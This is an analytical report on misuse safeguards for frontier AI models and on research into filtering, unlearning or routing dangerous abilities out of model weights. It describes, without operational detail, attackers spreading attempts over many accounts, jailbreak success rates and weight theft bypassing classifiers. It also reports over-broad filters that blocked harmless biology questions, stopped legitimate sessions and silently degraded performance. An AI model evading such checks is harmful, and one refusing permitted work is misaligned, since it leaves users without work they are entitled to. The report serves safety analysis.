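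The same concentration makes monitoring less useful. If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average, and the first 19 leave flags on the account. Ordinary users would almost never collect that many. But the biologists would collect about eight flags for every 20 harmless requests, so a reviewer who only counted flags could easily mistake them for an attacker who was still trying. Vetting helps because it removes known biologists from the group that the strict filter screens. An attacker can respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models' abilities already use thousands of fake accounts.

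### Published error rates and complaints

Developers publish figures about their filters, but few of them correspond to the two rates in this calculation. According to Forrester, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 fell back to another model in under 5% of sessions. That figure combines correct and mistaken flags. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and the September release cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the starting rates are unstated. Part of the second reduction came from the decision to permit the search for flaws, which changed what the class covers, not how accurate the classifier is.

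Fewer figures are available on missed requests. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got past the model, before any classifier could block them, was therefore 8.5% for Astra, down from 41% for Sol. The rate of over 99% that *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports for Anthropic's July filter applies only to the technique behind the June order. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from outside organisations and found no evidence of a way round the safeguards that it would rate as critical. This is reassuring, but it doesn't provide an error rate, and attackers will keep trying after the tests end.

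Legitimate users noticed the false alarms immediately. Anthropic had chosen to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than hold the model back for weeks or months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions sometimes comically broad. Users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

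The August update helped patients, students and doctors more than researchers. Fable still redirected questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work. Many of their tasks are both beneficial and dangerous. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make some live vaccines against it. A classifier good enough to separate questions about blood tests from questions about growing viruses still can't distinguish a vaccine developer's question about growing a virus from an identical one asked by somebody planning an attack.

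Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had similarly warned customers that its safeguards may stop legitimate work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when a business uses the model through its own software, the task ends.

These users can at least see that a safeguard was triggered. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against using it to develop competing AI systems, which made the model less helpful with no notice to users. Anthropic estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted and criticised. Customers can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about, and they may mistake the weaker performance for the model's real level of ability. An outside examiner could make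 the same mistake and put the model in too low a class.

### An ability that stays in the model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company could make Fable generally available only because it trusted those filters, and they have more misuse to prevent as models become more capable. A filter that misses one harmful request in twenty may be acceptable when the answer saves an attacker a week, but much less so when it supplies expertise the attacker could not have found elsewhere.

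Anthropic will also judge when the filters are good enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with plans and recommendations, on the grounds that a developer that stopped alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead.

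These arrangements limit access. The ability to write exploits is in the weights that serve Fable's users, as Anthropic demonstrates whenever it gives the same weights to an approved Mythos customer. Someone who finds a reliable way past the classifiers gets that ability without further training, which is what worried the US government in June. Stealing the weights avoids the classifiers entirely, because they are separate programs, so Anthropic's policy treats protection against theft as part of the same safeguard.

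Restricting access is practical because a developer can change what a user is allowed to do without retraining the main model. Anthropic opened access to everyday biology in August and to the search for flaws in September, and can close either again if somebody misuses it. Removing an ability from the weights would be harder to reverse and would also take it away from defenders.

To pass the limitation test, Anthropic would have to show that someone with ordinary access to Fable completes each excluded task at a rate below a stated ceiling, even after many attempts and with help from Opus and other companies' models. The published refusal rates and searches for ways around the safeguards provide part of this evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a ceiling, so nobody outside the companies can say how much misuse a scope can allow before it counts as a failure.

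## Experiments on separating one ability from the rest of a model

If a developer could remove the ability to write exploits from a model such as Claude Fable and leave its other abilities intact, a declared class would describe the model itself, not just the filters around it. Researchers have studied whether abilities can be separated this way by comparing test scores across many models, training models without certain text, and trying to remove or isolate an ability within one model. The results are fairly encouraging for knowledge of biology and much less so for hacking.

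### What test scores have in common

Suppose a hundred models are scored on a mathematics test and a programming test. If the models that do well on one usually do well on the other, a single number for each model, roughly its average, preserves most of the information in the two scores. Psychologists developed factor analysis to find such patterns in people's scores on many tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to AI by treating tasks as the test questions and models as the test-takers. Factor analysis separates the variation that several tests share from the variation peculiar to one test. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, and then further averages that account for the rest.

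If the scores are on a common scale and every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the best single component explains a share

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. Five tests with correlations of 0.875 give 90%. The number of tests matters as well. One component would explain 20% of the variation in five completely unrelated tests, but only 2.5% in forty.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) analyses open models from 21 families. Its largest component is a general ability, the next emphasises mathematics and programming, and a third mainly reflects programming. Later analyses find one dominant component. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a few well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers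 many more models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines the data behind an earlier version of the group's index, which now combines 41 tests into one score.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 97%, by three components |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90%, by one component |
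| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Tests from 2023 onwards | About half, by one component |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each analysis used different models and tests. Researchers also disagree about how many abilities there are. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found one the same year. The *ADELE technical blog*, on evaluating AI abilities, attributes this disagreement partly to test collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability.

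Still, scores on different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests of different categories. This pattern could help a regulator choose which models to examine. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ruan and colleagues' components predicted results on complex tasks outside the original seven tests more accurately than training compute or model size did.

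But a correlation across models doesn't show that two abilities are inseparable within one model. Suppose several companies each sell a package of two unrelated programs, one for translation and one for software repair, and richer companies spend more on both. The packages would rank in the same order on tests of translation and repair, and one component would explain nearly all the variation in scores. Yet deleting the translation program from a package wouldn't affect how well the other program repaired software.

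In what Epoch AI calls a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and a developer can only raise or lower the whole. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in a second component of the scores, which was only borderline significant. Models score high on this component if they work well as agents but are weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

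Low correlations are also inconclusive. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The two abilities may be independent, or the models may have been too similar for the tests to rank them reliably. To find out whether one ability depends on another, researchers have to change how they train a model and see which abilities change.

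### Leaving biology out of the training data

The simplest change is to remove text on a dangerous subject before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, but some read filtered text. The filter had up to two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data.
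2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reviewed the remaining documents and discarded those it rated as probably relevant to biological threats.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search flagged. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

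To measure what the models had lost, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to dangerous work. A model can score well above chance without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models by having them rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

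The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on 53 non-biology subjects, physical common sense and reading comprehension, and the researchers saw no overall loss outside biology. However, these models were modest, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. In a stronger model, discarding one document in twelve could have side effects that these tests would miss.

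The gap also persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. That is about 0.05% of the tokens in the original run, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that it is not much training in absolute terms.

The gap largely disappeared when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, which showed that they could still read and use a technical passage about facts they had not learned. Filtering protects less if a model can search the web and the information is public, although a person could search for it too. A developer could also use this result by connecting the model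 to a restricted database only for approved users. Each user's scope would then depend on which documents the model could open for them.

Anthropic's published results are more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed pretraining documents that a classifier rated as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering reduced the score above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, programming and ordinary chemistry and biology showed no significant drop, though a more aggressive filter would have lowered the chemistry and biology scores somewhat. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance on WMDP that the experiment could not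 show a large effect. Chen and colleagues left to future work the question of how durable the difference between the two models is.

They also had trouble telling which filter would work. The classifier that best recognised harmful text in a set of artificial examples did not help when they added it to the filter, and the model's score on the dangerous questions rose slightly. An examiner who checked only the classifier's accuracy would have been misled, possibly because the artificial examples differed too much from real training documents.

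Some developers already filter the training data for models they release. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in the documentation for its open-weight model that it had removed harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, before training. Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how much difference the filtering makes.

### Filtering words instead of documents

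Removing whole documents also removes harmless text, such as the rest of an article on water-efficient farming that may mention salmonella in only one sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medicine and tried to keep biology, which is a similar problem because the two subjects overlap.

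A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. Context matters because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the models could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced the medical tokens, so the models never saw them.

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, some of them on text with the medical tokens blanked out. At the largest size, an unfiltered model matched the token-filtered model at predicting medical text with only one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It needed about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The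 token-filtered models did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

A model without medical knowledge can still recognise medical text, and the models trained on text with blanks were easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine control over several removed subjects. For example, a developer who removed all of medicine would find it harder to train the model to treat questions on these two branches differently. The developer would have to set the boundaries between classes before training, and might have to retrain the model to change them.

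### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a model that already has it, which is much cheaper than training a new one. Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024 together with an unlearning method called RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects text on the subject to remove and other text on subjects to keep.
2. When the model reads text on the unwanted subject, further training pushes its internal activity towards a random pattern, so that the later layers have little useful information to work with.
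3. When the model reads the other text, the training penalises changes from its original activity. This is meant to protect general performance.

Unlearning can at first look more effective than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model treated with RMU was initially much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it recovered far sooner. At the largest size, matching an ordinary model took it about a thirteenth as much further training as it took the model that had seen blanks. Most of the ability had evidently remained latent, so a low score right after unlearning would be poor evidence for declaring it absent.

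### Confining an ability to part of the network

A developer can also let the model learn a dangerous subject, but only in a part of the network that can be removed later. During training, software compares the model's prediction of each token with the actual token and calculates a gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would reduce the error. Normally all the weights change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way for the developer to choose which weights learn from which text. The method multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. The mask is usually made of ones and zeros, and a zero blocks the change.

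Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. The model had 254 million parameters, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The method has four parts:

1. The developer reserves a few weights in every layer for biology. In this case they belonged to one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
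2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change.
3. On some articles labelled as other subjects, the software sets the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole network in the usual way.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues compared this with two ways of filtering the training data. One filter removed only biology articles, and the stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. On general subjects, it performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million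 tokens of further biology training to recover to the level of an unfiltered model, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

Masking also tolerates labelling mistakes better, which is useful because accurate labels are hard to get. According to Shilov and colleagues, one classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, confining the Spanish to reserved weights but leaving a fifth of it unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, they absorbed most of the unlabelled Spanish too.

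In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at the companies AE Studio and Anthropic extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer, beside a large core that is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiment the core learned from it only half the time. On general text the core always learns, and the method sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module so that the core learns to work with it.

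The main model had 800 million parameters and four modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. This is close to building a user's scope into the model. A virology laboratory could use the version with only the virology module, and the public could use the version with no modules. With a module off, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model never trained on it, while its general performance stayed close to normal.

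In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models on two million short children's stories so that the models' ability on four of the 48 topics could be removed. They scored the models by "compute ratio". A score of 1 means a model predicts a kind of story as well as an ordinary model does, and 0.5 means it predicts them only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

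| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix, modules with no shared core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM nearly matches the filtered models but took one training run instead of five. With MaxEnt, the removed topics came back almost completely, which fits the earlier evidence on unlearning.

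The score of 0.77 for removed topics also reflects how much a subject shares with everything else. Removing what a model learned from stories about aliens leaves its general command of English and of how stories usually go, which accounts for most of its success at predicting the next word. DEMix did badly even on the topics it was supposed to keep, because each module had to learn basic English separately. On the separation test, a developer can remove the topic of aliens while keeping English, but not the reverse, and restricting access requires only the former.

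Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the removed subjects fell further behind the rest as size increased, as measured by the compute ratio. They add that this ratio is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A regulator who set a fixed ceiling on performance at dangerous tasks would need the absolute figure, and a large enough model might exceed the ceiling even with the module off.

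Removed abilities can sometimes be restored, and users can sometimes combine permitted tasks into an excluded one, so a model with a module switched off would still have to pass the limitation test. The researchers also don't know how further training to follow instructions, which every commercial assistant requires, would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

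### Knowledge and skill

Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training documents works for precise scientific facts because a model can learn them only from a small share of those documents. Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on particular facts. Hacking raises a different difficulty because programmers also use much of the skill it requires.

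Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, is the most direct evidence on this point. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws. It attributes these abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

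Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. Epoch AI compared results on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

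It is unclear from Anthropic's statement whether removing text about hacking would have prevented this. Training data can include a lot of text about security even when no training is aimed at it, and the company did not report training a second version without such text. But filtering could not have removed descriptions of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, because nobody had written any. One flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It involved two small mistakes in the code that keeps track of received data, and it could crash the computer when a very large number wrapped round to a negative one. Programmers learn early that numbers can wrap round, because this also causes faults in ordinary software, and a model that didn't understand it would be worse at repairing programs.

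A developer could leave out lists of known flaws and descriptions of attack techniques, which might slow an attacker who needed them, but not the skills of reading code and testing it with unexpected input, because repairing a crashing program takes the same skills.

Opus 4.6 is a partial counterexample. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had described it as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and it almost never succeeded in writing an exploit on its own. But this gap seems to have been a stage in the models' development, not a separation that Anthropic had built. The next general improvement raised both abilities, so a regulator who had declared Opus 4.6 safe for this reason could not have assumed that its successor was safe too.

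Biology also requires more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP tests facts, while making a weapon may also require planning, interpreting images and using tools. Legitimate laboratories need those skills too, and the filtered models did well when given information in the prompt, which suggests that filtering leaves at least some of the skills intact. A model with better reasoning might also infer some of the missing facts from the biology it retains. Still, a developer can withhold facts that few honest users need, and there may be no equally effective equivalent for hacking.

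GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't yet show that the ability to exploit software flaws can be separated from the ability to repair them. The module learned from about 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the text of similar papers. A model could lose the knowledge in those papers and still find a flaw by reading code. A more informative experiment would start with a model that can already write exploits, confine as much security text as possible to a module, switch the module off, and count how many flaws the model could still repair and how many it could still exploit.
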